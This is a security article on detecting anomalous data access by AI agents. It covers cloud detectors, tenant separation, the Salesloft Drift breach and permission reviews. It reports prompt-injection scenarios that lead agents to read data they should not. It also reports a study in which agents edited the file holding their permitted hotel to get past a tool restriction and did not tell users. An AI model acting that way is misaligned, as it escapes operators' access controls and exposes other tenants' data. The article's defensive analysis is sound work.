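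| Cost harvesting | The average amount of text going into and out of the model, together with other unusual signals |
| Direct prompt injection | Whether a separate AWS filter detected an attack in the prompt |

The baselines therefore cover how an identity uses AI models. Every feature that AWS lists concerns calls to a model, and AWS doesn't mention the data that an agent reads, though it doesn't present the list as complete. GuardDuty also collects log entries from AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, but AWS doesn't describe a baseline of the tools or tables that those agents use.

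GuardDuty could raise an alert if a thief copied the support agent's credentials and called the model from a laptop, because the network address and client software would be new. But if a planted instruction in a customer's email led the real agent to read payroll, the agent would still call its usual model from its usual server, so those calls would match its baseline.

A very large payroll read might still have an indirect effect, because the agent would send the table's contents to the model and increase the amount of input text. But GuardDuty reports cost harvesting only if there is another unusual signal, and an ordinary-sized read would probably not stand out. All three alerts also have a default severity of "low", so an operator who reviews only serious alerts would not see them.

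The standard version of GuardDuty looks for unusual patterns in the calls that an identity makes to AWS services. Macie, another AWS service, searches stored files for sensitive data and examines how identities access those files. Neither would necessarily detect an agent's first read of one table in a database.

### Choosing signals for each agent

An AWS customer that wants to monitor the data an agent reads may have to choose and record the measurements itself. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends different measurements for different types of agent, because one general threshold would either raise false alarms or miss real problems.

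| Type of agent | Suggested measurements |
|---|---|
| Customer support | Outgoing emails, and retrievals of other customers' data |
| Coding | Code commits, and commands executed |
| Data analysis | Database queries, and queries that combine several tables |

CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, can learn a normal range for each measurement and raise an alarm when a value falls outside it. If the support agent normally retrieves up to three records an hour that don't belong to the customer in the ticket, a jump to 400 would be far outside that range. This method is suited to detecting the bulk copying that Canale's first detectors missed.

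A daily access count alone doesn't detect first-time access, because one payroll read among 333 accesses barely changes the total. But an operator could count the tables that an agent opened today for the first time in a month. That number would usually be near zero for the support agent, so even one new table might trigger an alarm. This count would work less well for a data-analysis agent, which may need new tables every day.

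AWS also suggests tracking how well the agent does its work, such as whether it chooses the right tools, since a sudden drop in quality could be an early sign of trouble. The drop could also have a harmless cause, such as a worse model.

When an alarm is serious enough, AWS recommends isolating the agent automatically:

1. Save the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. Attach a rule to its identity that denies all access.
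3. Notify the systems that depend on it, so that they can switch to a fallback.

The first two steps must happen in this order, or investigators may lose evidence of what the agent was doing. Stopping the agent's program without denying the agent access is not enough, since someone could restart the program with the same permissions. AWS also advises requiring more than one person to approve the agent's return, and testing the procedure every quarter.

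If the support agent serves every clerk at the furniture shop, automatically isolating it after a false alarm would stop all of their requests. An operator could therefore isolate the agent automatically only in extreme cases, such as when it accesses 400 unrelated records in an hour, and have an analyst review an alert about access to a single new table.

### Google's three layers

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that reads an agent's logs and traces, which are step-by-step records of a session. It works in three layers:

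1. Simple statistical and machine-learning models find unusual sessions and discard most ordinary ones.
2. A more expensive analysis examines the remaining sessions, decides whether each is a threat and explains the decision in words.
3. A detailed analysis looks at individual tool calls and their inputs.

This resembles Canale's system, in which detectors that need little compute chose the alerts for a language model to review. In both systems, the later layers can't detect an attack that the first layer discards. If the first layer kept 80% of harmful sessions and the second recognised 75% of those, the service would detect 60% of harmful sessions. Google doesn't publish either layer's rate.

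The service checks for problems such as unsafe tool use, misuse of another identity's authority, endless loops and agents that abandon their assigned role. Google doesn't describe a baseline of the resources that each agent normally uses. The support agent's payroll read might therefore raise an alert because it is unrelated to the customer's ticket, even if the agent has read payroll before. An agent's first read of a resource might not raise an alert if it seemed to fit the task.

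Google analyzes the agent's actions after they happen, in what it calls near real time, so the analysis doesn't slow the agent down. The findings appear in Google's security dashboard. Google doesn't describe any automatic blocking.

Google limits which agents can use the service. An agent must meet several conditions:

- It runs on Google's Agent Runtime.
- Its developers built it with the Python version of Google's Agent Development Kit, release 1.2 or later.
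- Its logs and traces are stored in the same US region.
- Its logs include the contents of prompts and responses.

The operator must also enable the analysis for each agent, and Google asks new customers to request access through a form. On a multi-tenant platform, the last condition in the list would require the operator to store the messages of every retailer whose agent it wanted to monitor. Some retailers may also object to having their data stored in the United States.

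### Older agents and a hand-built rule

Microsoft's agent protections apply only to agents with an Agent ID, a type of identity that Entra now provides for agents. Graewer (2026) points out in *Detecting AI agents and non-human identities in Microsoft Sentinel* that many older agents don't have one. These include in-house programs that sign in as ordinary applications, and agents that customers built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building tool, before enabling Agent ID. Entra's registry lists them as "Has Agent ID: No".

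The baseline and policies designed for agents don't cover agents that still use workload identities, the accounts that ordinary programs use. Microsoft has separate risk detections for those accounts. Graewer, a member of Microsoft's user forum, therefore goes slightly too far in arguing that operators must monitor these agents with their own rules until they can move them to the new system.

One of Graewer's rules records the network addresses that each application used over 14 days and flags any new address on the following day. It works for addresses because programs usually run from the same few places. The same idea can detect first-time access to a resource. The version below, for Microsoft's Sentinel monitoring product, replaces addresses with the names of resources:

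```
let signins = AADServicePrincipalSignInLogs
    | where tostring(ResultType) == "0";
let known = signins
    | where TimeGenerated between (ago(15d) .. ago(1d))
    | distinct AppId, ResourceDisplayName;
signins
| where TimeGenerated > ago(1d)
| join kind=leftanti known on AppId, ResourceDisplayName
| summarize FirstSeen = min(TimeGenerated)
    by ServicePrincipalName, AppId, ResourceDisplayName
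```

The first two lines select successful sign-ins. The next three list every pair of application and resource from the 14-day baseline. The rest of the rule removes those pairs from the past day's sign-ins and shows when each remaining pair first appeared. If a support agent used the order and invoice services during the baseline and signs in to the payroll service today, the rule returns one row for payroll.

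The rule is easy to understand, but it treats every new resource as equally suspicious. It doesn't use lift or peer groups, so a first visit to a holiday calendar gets the same alert as a first visit to payroll. Its baseline covers only 14 days, so most visits to a service that an agent uses about once a month will look new. A resource that causes an alert today joins the baseline tomorrow, unless the operator excludes flagged pairs until someone has reviewed them.

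Graewer's advice on reducing false alerts also applies to resources. A new application has no baseline, so everything it does looks new, and an operator may want to exclude it for the first 14 days. If an application's network addresses change often, Graewer suggests comparing their networks instead of the exact addresses. Similarly, if an agent regularly opens new tables or files, an operator can compare databases or folders instead. This produces fewer alerts but would hide the support agent's first payroll read if payroll shares a database with invoices.

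The sign-in log usually identifies only a service, so to find new tables, the operator would have to apply the rule to the database's own access log. Entra doesn't send applications' sign-ins to Sentinel by default, so the operator also has to turn on that log. Otherwise, the rule searches an empty log table and returns no alerts, which is easy to mistake for an absence of anomalies.

The same rule could probably cover newer agents with few changes, because Datadog found that Entra logs their sign-ins in the same format as those of other applications. An operator might run it alongside ID Protection to help learn which first-time accesses Microsoft's detector leaves out, since the rule's baseline and threshold are known.

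Other providers have similar gaps. Google's service can't discover an agent that runs outside its Agent Runtime. GuardDuty's baseline requires calls to models on AWS, so an agent that stores its data on AWS but uses another provider's model would have no baseline.

### Microsoft's plan to adjust access

On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced a more flexible system, in which an agent's access would change with its risk. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* describes three main parts:

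- Dynamic Permissions would give an agent only the access it needs for an approved task, and remove that access when the task ends.
- Dynamic Agent Risk would continuously estimate the agent's risk from its identity, activity, devices and network connections, and from the data it can reach.
- Dynamic Conditional Access would restrict the agent as that risk rises.

Under this plan, an agent would start with no permanent permissions and could never have more access than its user, according to Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu*. The system would also check the agent's tool calls, the origin and sensitivity of the data it handles, and whether its actions still match what the user wanted. This would account for the purpose of an access, which a baseline of past behaviour leaves out.

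In Microsoft's example, an agent that processes expenses reads a document with suspicious instructions and then tries to do something unrelated. The system removes the agent's permission to approve expenses but lets it keep reviewing them. If the risk keeps rising, the system can require a person's approval, isolate the agent or stop it. The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* adds that an organisation could restrict a risky agent without locking out the employee who uses it.

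False alarms are less disruptive when an agent is restricted gradually instead of blocked completely. If a detector wrongly flags the support agent, the agent might lose the ability to send refunds but could still look up orders, so Dana could continue part of her work instead of having to stop.

However, the right restriction depends on the possible harm. Removing the power to approve expenses prevents fraud because the harm comes from the approval. If a planted instruction tells the support agent to list salaries, the harm comes from reading the data, and a system that blocks only changes would not stop it. An operator would need a different policy for sensitive data, such as blocking access to payroll at a lower risk level than access to orders.

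Microsoft also plans to use AI agents, which it calls Guardian Agents, to investigate changes in risk and recommend or apply restrictions. People would set the policies and keep control of important decisions. Automating this work may be necessary at Microsoft's scale, since the company says it already has hundreds of thousands of agents. But a language model that investigates an attack can accept an innocent explanation for it, as Gemini did in Canale's tests. It may also have to read the planted instruction that misled the agent it is investigating.

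The Guardian Agents are part of Project Perception, a wider Microsoft security system. Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026) reported that Perception became generally available in November. Some features from the October announcement may not be ready, however, and Clubic described most of the access controls as plans.

### How the services compare

The services differ mainly in the logs they use and how they define normal behaviour. The last row assumes that an operator runs the resource rule once a day.

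| Detector | Log source | Unit of baseline | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entra ID Protection | Agents' activity in Entra ID | Agent with an Agent ID | After the event; length not stated | Raises the risk level, and a policy can block the agent |
| GuardDuty AI Protection | Calls to models on AWS | IAM identity and account | Not stated | Creates an alert |
| AWS's recommended measurements | Whatever the operator records | One measurement for one agent | AWS aims for isolation within minutes | Raises an alarm, and can remove access |
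| Google Agent Anomaly Detection | Logs and traces, including prompts | None described | Near real time, after the event | Creates an alert |
| 14-day resource rule | Applications' sign-ins to services | Application | Up to a day | Lists new resources for an analyst |

Entra ID Protection and the 14-day rule are the closest match for the support agent's first payroll read if payroll is a separate service. If payroll is a table in the finance database, the operator probably needs a measurement or rule based on the database's own log. Google's service examines individual tool calls, so it might detect the read in either case if the trace shows it clearly.

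None of the three companies gives a false positive rate, precision or recall for these detectors in its documentation. Microsoft comes closest in its pages on human users, where it says that one detection, for unusual login tokens, has a higher than normal chance of false positives at low and medium risk, but it gives no figure.

The missing figures matter most for automatic blocking. Before turning it on, an operator can estimate the false positive rate by running the detector for a month with alerts only, then checking how many of the flagged agents were doing legitimate work. To estimate how much the detector misses, the operator could have a test agent build a normal history and then open resources it doesn't need. The test should include new tables within familiar services as well as new services, because the documentation is least clear about table-level access.

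## Separation between tenants, in tests and in incidents

When the furniture shop's support agent reads the shop's own payroll, the access is unusual but may be legitimate. If it reads the payroll of a lamp shop on the same platform, tenant separation has failed. To catch this, the monitor needs a fixed rule that an agent may receive data only from tenants its credential covers, and it doesn't need to estimate how likely the read was.

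A baseline could even hide the failure. Suppose a software error sends one in ten of the support agent's reads to the lamp shop's records. After a month, such a read has a surprisal of about 3 bits, compared with nearly 10 for a refund, so the monitor treats the error as routine. The fixed rule would have raised an alert at the first such read. It should also almost never fire on harmless activity, so an operator can safely use it to block reads.

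Some credentials cover several tenants, which complicates the rule. For example, a management company might own both shops and run one agent for them.

| What the agent reads | Permitted | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp shop's payroll, with a credential for the furniture shop only | No | A fixed rule |
| The furniture shop's payroll, with the same credential | Yes | A baseline |
| The lamp shop's invoices during a furniture-shop ticket, with a credential for both shops | Yes | A rule that compares the data's tenant with the ticket's tenant |

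### Checking permissions during a search

The boundary can fail during an ordinary search, without any attacker. Agents often search by meaning. The platform splits documents into chunks and returns those closest in meaning to the question. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, point out that this method ranks chunks by relevance without checking permission. If the lamp shop's returns policy is the best match for Dana's question, a shared index will return it.

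OGX, an open-source system, labels each chunk of a document with its tenant when the document arrives. When a user searches, the server checks whether the user's attributes, such as team or project, permit access to the collection. It then removes any chunk labelled for another tenant before passing the rest to the model. Tenants can share one model because it never receives one tenant's text when answering another.

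Arceo and Narsing created three tenants with 100 documents each on overlapping topics. In each configuration, they ran 300 searches for another tenant's documents and counted a search as a leak if it returned at least one forbidden chunk. Without the check, 98% to 100% of the searches leaked, compared with none when it was on. They also ran 90 searches that contained prompt injections, of which 62% to 80% leaked without the check and none with it. The injections probably didn't cause those leaks, since searches without them leaked more often.

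The zero isn't very surprising, because a filter that removes every chunk with another tenant's label can't leak that tenant's data if the labels are correct. The test mainly confirms that the filter works on this path. It doesn't cover documents that someone uploads under the wrong tenant. A mock login service supplied the users' identities, so the test also provides little evidence about errors in a real one.

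The check added about 19 milliseconds to each search. Contacting the login service took about 14, finding the tenant's document store about 5, and evaluating the rules less than 1. A hosted model took 3 to 7 seconds to answer, so users would hardly notice the delay. The check must run on the server because an attacker who controls the client program can skip any check that runs in the client. Moving the agent's whole loop of model and tool calls to the server added about 3 seconds per request and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle under heavy load.

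Filtering can also leave the agent with almost no results. The small database in the test couldn't filter while it searched, so it fetched five times as many chunks as it needed, from all tenants, and then discarded the forbidden ones. With 100 chunks in the index, the agent received all the relevant results. With 1,000 it received 10% of them, and with 50,000 it received 0.2%, because other tenants' chunks had filled the list. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the tenant filter during the search.

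If the platform writes its log before the filter runs, nearly every search will appear to touch other tenants' documents, and the fixed rule will raise constant false alarms. The rule needs a log of what the server returned to the agent.

### Taking the choice of tenant away from the agent

Many tools require the caller to name the tenant. A hotel-booking tool might take a hotel number, and the service then checks that the caller may use that hotel. This works for a program with fixed code, but an attacker's text can change which number an agent chooses.

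Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, studied this problem on their own company's hotel-management platform. Their title refers to the confused deputy, with the added difficulty that a language model's choices vary and that instructions and data reach it through the same channel. If E(p) is the set of tenants that principal p may use, one successful injection can reach

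Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for every t in E(p)

For the manager of a single hotel, that is one hotel's data, but for a company with forty hotels, it is the data of all forty, even if the user is working on only one.

Their solution removes the hotel number from the tool. The server takes the permitted hotels from a signed token and adds a filter to each database query, in a layer beneath the agent. It must also filter every table that the query joins. In the company's database, about two fifths of the links between tables crossed a tenant boundary at least once. In the worst case, 15.72% of rows did, because a returning guest's record might come from a hotel they had visited before. A query that filtered only the bookings table could therefore disclose guests' names and phone numbers from another hotel.

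The team tested three versions of the tool in 373 trials with eight model configurations. The user's credential covered three hotels, but the task concerned only one. In the most realistic trials, the user asked for another hotel's figures to make a "cross-property comparison".

| Version of the tool | Trials with this request | Observed attempts to read the other hotel | Attempts the tool served |
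|---|---|---|---|
| The agent names the hotel | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| The tool has no hotel argument | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| The agent names the hotel, with an instruction to stay within one | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Baig and colleagues count the 26 reads as leaks, but the reads stayed within the user's permissions, and a manager of three hotels may well need such a comparison. The result is best read as evidence that permission checks can't confine an agent to its current task.

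The instruction in the last row has weaker evidence behind it than removing the argument does, though the two look equally effective. Fifteen of its 33 trials used GPT-5.6 models, which had also refused without the instruction. The other 18 used Claude, which had complied every time without it. Claude leaked nothing in those 18 trials, but that is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 18%, and another model might ignore the instruction altogether.

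Models also differed widely in how they handled more obvious attacks. With the version of the tool that let the agent name the hotel, planted or fake-authority instructions caused leaks in 46 of 132 trials. Claude and the GPT-5.6 models leaked in none, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 27 of 36. The other two versions had no leaks in 108 such trials, but the team ran those only with Claude and GPT-5.6, which hadn't leaked with the first version either, so the result is little evidence that the other versions are safer.

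Removing the argument didn't stop every agent. In 12 of the 56 trials in the middle row, the agent used its command-line access to change the file that stored its permitted hotel, then called the tool again. Eleven of these agents ran on Gemini and one on an older GPT model, and none told the user. The company's live system uses a signed token instead of a file, so an agent can't change its own permissions this way. The live system rejected all seven kinds of missing, altered or forged credential that the team tried.

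Tenant separation in the live system still depends on a single software module that adds the tenant filter, because the database account behind it can read every hotel's data. Any code that opens its own connection can bypass the filter, although the team's analysis found no tool that does. The team has also run a stronger design, in which the database itself rejects unfiltered queries, but only on a local copy.

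The stronger design was also faster for users with many hotels. In the live version, a query for three hotels took 452 milliseconds, compared with 65 without the extra filters, and a query for 15 hotels took about 10 seconds. A missing database index probably causes most of this delay, so isolation may slow queries much less at other companies.

### A wrong-tenant query that looks correct

The hotel platform's log records which tables a query touched but not which filters it applied. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that a query for the wrong tenant therefore looks the same as a correct one if it falls within the user's permissions.

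The management company owns the furniture shop and the lamp shop, and the agent's credential covers both. When Dana asks about order 4471 at the furniture shop, the agent first has to select a shop. It selects the lamp shop, which also has an order 4471.

| | Correct query | Wrong query |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Invoices | Invoices |
| Filter | Furniture shop, order 4471 | Lamp shop, order 4471 |
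| Result | Dana's customer's invoice | A stranger's invoice |
| Log entry | 09:02:14, support-agent, invoices, allowed | 09:02:14, support-agent, invoices, allowed |

The agent may now send the stranger's name and address to Dana's customer. No detector that reads this log can find the error, because both queries produce the same entry and thus the same surprisal, lift and count. If the stranger complains later, an investigator can't determine how often the error has happened.

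The platform could solve most of this by also recording the tenant of the ticket, which the agent must not be able to change, and the tenant of each row the database returns. A fixed rule could then raise an alert whenever the two differ, with exceptions for tasks such as comparisons between shops. Recording the complete filter would reveal more but would also copy order numbers and customers' names into the log.

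The team's experiment provides some evidence for this approach, because its test log did record which hotel was in force at each call. Twelve agents changed their permitted hotel, five by creating a new file and seven by editing the original. The team's first detector checked for unfamiliar file paths, so it found only the five agents that had created a new file. When the detector compared the hotel in force with the assigned one, it found all 12.

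Even a detailed log can attribute an access to the wrong principal. Some agents in the experiment picked up a file that belonged to another trial, and the log attributed their reads to that trial. As a result, one Claude agent appeared to have obeyed an injection that it had refused. The team discovered the mistake from the timestamps. On a live platform, if an attacker stole an agent's credential, the same error would add the attacker's accesses to that agent's baseline.

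### Can a shared baseline decide one tenant's access?

Recording tenants makes it possible to enforce separation, but also to combine several tenants' histories into one baseline. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, proposes a condition that limits how a platform could use such a baseline. Faramesh is a gate between agents and their tools. For each action, it returns one of three decisions: permit, deny, or defer, which holds the action until something changes, such as a person approving it. For any two tenants i and j, the decision must satisfy

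Eval(A, Pᵢ, Sᵢ) ⊥ Pⱼ, Sⱼ

A is the action, P is a tenant's policies and S is its current state, such as how much its agents have spent today. The symbol ⊥ means "does not depend on". The lamp shop's policies, actions and data must therefore have no effect on what the furniture shop's agent may do. Fatmi argues that this keeps one tenant's rules from affecting another's and makes audits simpler.

A score from a pooled baseline breaks this condition if it can block an action. In the earlier example, the first payroll read by the furniture shop's new support agent scored 16.7 bits under the peer-weighted formula. Suppose its peers are support agents at other retailers, which have made a million accesses, ten of them to payroll. If the gate blocks any first-time access above 15 bits, it blocks this read. But if another retailer's support agents then read payroll 24 more times, the same request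 scores just under 15 bits and succeeds, though nothing at the furniture shop has changed.

An attacker with an account at one retailer could use this to weaken the protection of all the others. The platform can limit the effect by counting the retailers whose support agents read payroll, instead of the number of reads, so each retailer counts only once. This makes manipulation harder but doesn't satisfy Fatmi's condition.

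Pausing an action for approval also breaks the condition, since "defer" is one of the gate's decisions. An alert doesn't break it directly, because the gate doesn't use alerts to decide. The alert might still lead an analyst to revoke the agent's token, in which case other tenants' data would have influenced the furniture shop's access through the analyst. That seems acceptable if the analyst first finds supporting evidence in the furniture shop's own log.

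Pooling tenants' activity gives new tenants a baseline and can reveal an attack that affects many tenants at once but looks minor at each. But tenants may not have agreed to let their activity shape a competitor's security, and the scores could also disclose something about that activity. For example, if only two retailers use a supplier's system, one could learn how heavily the other uses it from the score of its own agent's first access.

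Pooled blocking also makes past decisions hard to explain. Fatmi requires that the same action, policies and state always produce the same decision, so that an auditor can repeat it. To repeat a pooled decision about the furniture shop, the auditor would need every other retailer's counts from that moment. A platform could make decisions repeatable and stop live manipulation by freezing the pooled baseline and publishing it as a dated version. That version would still include data on other tenants' past behaviour, so it would meet the condition's purpose better than its exact terms.

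The safest arrangement is probably to use pooled scores only for alerts, and to base blocking on fixed rules and the tenant's own history. New tenants would then have weaker automatic protection for the first few weeks, which an operator could partly offset by giving those tenants' agents fewer permissions.

### Agent templates that several tenants use

Tenants may also share the credential behind their agents. In Microsoft's Entra, a software company can publish an agent template, called a blueprint, in its own tenant, and customers can each create up to 250 agents from it in theirs, according to Datadog Security Labs. Each agent has its own permissions, but they all sign in with the blueprint's credential, as Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) also found.

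Whoever controls that credential can therefore sign in as any agent made from the blueprint, in any customer's tenant. If 300 retailers each created a support agent from one blueprint, someone who stole the blueprint's credential could use all 300 agents. Datadog Security Labs demonstrated that an attacker who took over the publisher's tenant could then gain full control of a second tenant.

The fixed rule about tenants wouldn't detect this, because the log would show the furniture shop's agent reading the shop's own data. A baseline could help only if the thief signed in from a new address or opened a new table.

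Customers also have little warning of a problem with the credential itself. According to Datadog Security Labs, they can't see or manage the credentials of another company's blueprint, so they depend on the publisher to monitor for new ones. Customers' sign-in logs can show that the blueprint uses a secret string, a weaker type of credential than a certificate, but only after someone has signed in with it. Datadog recommends that customers create their own copy of the blueprint where possible, which keeps the credential in their own tenant. Otherwise, they should treat every permission they give the agent as a permission for its publisher.

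### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

Attackers exploited a similar concentration of credentials in August 2025. Drift, Salesloft's chat agent, answers visitors on companies' websites. It held an OAuth token for each customer whose records it worked with in Salesforce, a sales and support platform. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reported that the attackers had access to a Salesloft GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's AWS systems and took the tokens. *Salesloft Drift AI Supply Chain Attack*, an alert from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, reported that more than 700 organisations were affected.

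Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a detailed timeline of what the attackers did in its Salesforce tenant:

| Date and time (UTC) | Activity under Drift's credential |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Signs in and lists every type of record |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Retrieves the structure of support cases, then runs a broad query on them |
| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counts accounts, contacts and users; queries case-team history, user details and the organisation's record; checks the limits on requests |
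| 16 August, 19:28 | Counts the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11 to 11:15 | Signs in from a second address, exports the text of the cases and deletes the export job |

The export took just over three minutes. Deleting the job removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. The stolen text included passwords and keys that customers had pasted into messages. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the text and replaced them.

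Salesloft seems to have noticed the problem before these victims did. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App* describes a 20 August alert in which Salesloft said it had detected a security issue and cut the connections between Drift and Salesforce. Cloudflare didn't know its own data was involved until Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August, 11 days after the first sign-in and six days after the export. Workday, which makes business software, also learned of the problem on 23 August.

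The notices didn't reach Elastic, a search-software company. It investigated after the incident became public on 26 August and found that Drift's separate email connection had exposed one account. Google's report on the attacks, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), at first described a campaign against Salesforce data. An update on 28 August added that the attackers had also stolen email tokens, and it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

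### Whether a baseline would have caught it

A baseline of Drift's normal activity might have alerted Cloudflare on 14 August, three days before the export, which would have left time for an analyst to disable the token. That day the token was used to read the organisation's record and check the limits on requests, which a website chat agent probably has little reason to do. However, Cloudflare's account doesn't describe what Drift normally did. Some integrations list record types or check limits during routine synchronisation, so the same requests would have looked ordinary coming from them.

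First-time access is a weaker signal for the data the attackers took, because Drift's baseline would already have included support cases if Drift regularly opened them. A baseline for volume would have flagged the export, but the theft lasted three minutes, so an analyst who read the alert an hour later would have been too late. Only an automatic limit on bulk exports could have stopped it.

The sign-ins may have been the clearest signal. The attackers used one address from 12 to 16 August and another for the export. If Drift normally connected from a few fixed addresses, Graewer's 14-day rule for new addresses would have raised an alert at the first sign-in. Foulger (2026) likewise argues in *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* that behavioural baselines can give early warning when attackers use valid tokens. Foulger works for Darktrace, which sells such detection. Neither argument includes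 the number of false alerts the same rules would have raised on other integrations, so they show that a warning was possible but not that anyone would have acted on it.

Some victims may not have had the necessary records. Larsen and colleagues found that the attackers' deletions hadn't affected the logs, and recommended checking Salesforce's Event Monitoring for activity by the Drift user. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, gave similar advice but added "if enabled". A company without those logs couldn't have built a baseline of Drift's queries, and couldn't easily have determined afterwards what the attackers read.

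The incident also supports comparing activity across tenants. Both addresses in Cloudflare's timeline appear in the list that Larsen and colleagues published for all victims. A single company could see only an unfamiliar address on one integration, but Salesforce, which hosts all the tenants, might have seen Drift connect from the same new address at one customer after another. An alert based on that pattern needs only sign-in records, so it would reveal much less about each customer than a pooled baseline of the records that agents read.

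This evidence applies most directly to stolen credentials. The attackers ran their own scripts with the chat agent's token and didn't need to manipulate its model. If a planted instruction had misled the real agent instead, there would have been no new address to detect.

Salesforce responded by disabling the Drift connection on 27 August and all other Salesloft integrations the next day, according to its *Security Advisories*. Salesloft later said that it had improved its logging and limited privileges to the minimum necessary. Cloudflare advised companies to do the same for every outside application. If a chat agent only needs to open new support cases, a token that can't read existing ones would prevent an export like this even if nobody is watching the log.

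## Unused permissions, and how access logs inform a review

Before giving an agent a narrower token, an operator has to work out which permissions the agent doesn't need, usually from access logs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites findings that cloud accounts use only 1% of their permissions and that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows have more permissions than they need. The first figure is a share of permissions and the second is a share of workflows, and neither covers AI agents.

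### Where the 1% and the 99.8% come from

The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which used data from more than 500 risk assessments. Microsoft found a similar gap in its *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* and again in its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report*, which covers 209 million accounts.

| Report | Share of permissions that accounts used |
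|---|---|
| 2021 | Under 5%, for more than 90% of accounts |
| 2023 | 1% overall, and under 5% for programs' accounts |
| 2024 | 2% overall, and 3% for programs' accounts |

The percentages are low partly because cloud providers define so many permissions. Microsoft counted more than 40,000 in the 2023 report and found that over half of all accounts could use every one of them. An administrator who used 400 permissions in a quarter would have used only 1%. More than 60% of accounts had used no permissions for 90 days. Abandoned accounts need deleting, which is simpler than narrowing the permissions of working ones.

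Microsoft also had a commercial interest, as the 2023 and 2024 reports both invite readers to try Permissions Management, its product for finding and removing unused permissions. Neither report explains how it averaged across accounts. The 2024 report also states that programs' accounts outnumber people's ten to one, but its counts (174.3 million and 34.5 million) give a ratio of about five to one. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but even if the true share of permissions used were ten times higher, most would still be unused.

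The 99.8% figure comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022). A workflow is a script that GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, runs automatically, for example to test each change. At the time, GitHub gave every workflow a token that could read and write the repository (the project's store of code) unless the developer chose otherwise. Only about 900 of the 447,238 workflows set their own permissions, which leaves the 99.8% that did not.

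The figure therefore measures how rarely developers changed a default, not how many workflows had write access they never used. Some workflows certainly needed write access, because the sample favoured repositories that their own workflows modify.

GitHub changed this default in February 2023, making tokens read-only for new organisations but leaving existing organisations as they were (GitHub, 2023). Huang and Lin, in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, followed 18,938 workflows in popular, active repositories. The share with no permission settings fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024. Some of those workflows may now have read-only tokens, so the 74.9% isn't directly comparable with the 99.8%. Still, it suggests that most developers keep the permissions they start with, and people who set up agents probably do the same.

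*SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are add-ons that equip an agent for particular tasks, and confirmed excess privilege in 6,590 of them (9.6%). It looked for actions that went beyond the user's task. Much of that excess would appear in an access log as use, so a search for unused permissions would miss it. No study yet seems to have compared what deployed agents are permitted to do with what they did over several months.

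### The steps of a review

An access review examines one principal at a time. For an agent, a reviewer could work through eight steps:

1. List every permission the agent holds, including those it gets from groups, shared roles and the users it acts for.
2. Match each log entry to the permission that allowed it.
3. Note when the agent last used each permission, and for how many separate tasks.
4. Separate the permissions with no recorded use from those with occasional use.
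5. Ask the agent's owner what each doubtful permission is for and when the agent will next need it.
6. Remove the permission, or narrow it to fewer resources or to reading only.
7. Watch for refused requests and failed tasks.
8. Restore anything that proves necessary, and write down the reason so that the next reviewer doesn't remove it again.

The list in the first step should cover all the agent's systems together. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk, but together they let the agent combine data and take actions in ways that nobody approved as a whole.

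The second step can be hard because many logs record only the action, although Microsoft recommends including the role the agent used and the limits on it. The reviewer then has to look up which permission allows that action, and there may be several. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) used Google's published tables for 517 programming interfaces, which list the permissions that allow each method. Any one of the permissions listed for a method is enough to call it, and Google leaves the choice to the developer.

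Suppose an agent looks up a file's name and date. One permission covers the names and dates of all files, and another covers the full contents of only the files the agent created. Either would allow the lookup, and neither includes everything in the other. Ranking permissions by privilege doesn't always decide between them. *Incomparable Minima* describes two permissions that are each sufficient and minimal and have the same value on Microsoft's own privilege scale.

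The reviewer can often resolve this by reading the whole log. If another entry shows the agent opening a file it created, the agent needs the second permission anyway, and the first may be unnecessary. Otherwise the reviewer has to decide which data would do more harm if it leaked.

### Tools that find unused access

Cloud providers automate parts of this work, as Parkinson and colleagues mention. In November 2023, AWS extended its IAM Access Analyzer to find unused access. The tool lists roles, passwords and access keys that have gone unused for a period the customer chooses. For roles still in use, it also lists the services and actions they haven't used. This covers most of steps 1 to 4 for an agent with its own AWS role, but the owner still has to decide what to do.

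Google's IAM recommender compares the permissions in a role with those that the principal has used, normally over 90 days. It then suggests removing the role or replacing it with a smaller one. It also tries to predict which unused permissions the principal will need later and keeps those in the suggested role. This should cause fewer failures than relying on recorded use alone, but the predictions could be worse for agents, whose work can change with a new model or tool.

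Other tools draft a new policy from a log. In June 2023, GitHub released one that monitors a workflow's runs and recommends the minimum permissions for them (GitHub, 2023). The Access Analyzer can draft a policy from up to 90 days of AWS logs. Its draft lists the actions that a role performed but leaves blanks for many of the resources, so a person has to fill in which tables or storage buckets the role may use. The Access Analyzer also doesn't identify individual reads of stored files, which often matter most for an agent.

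### From a log to a policy

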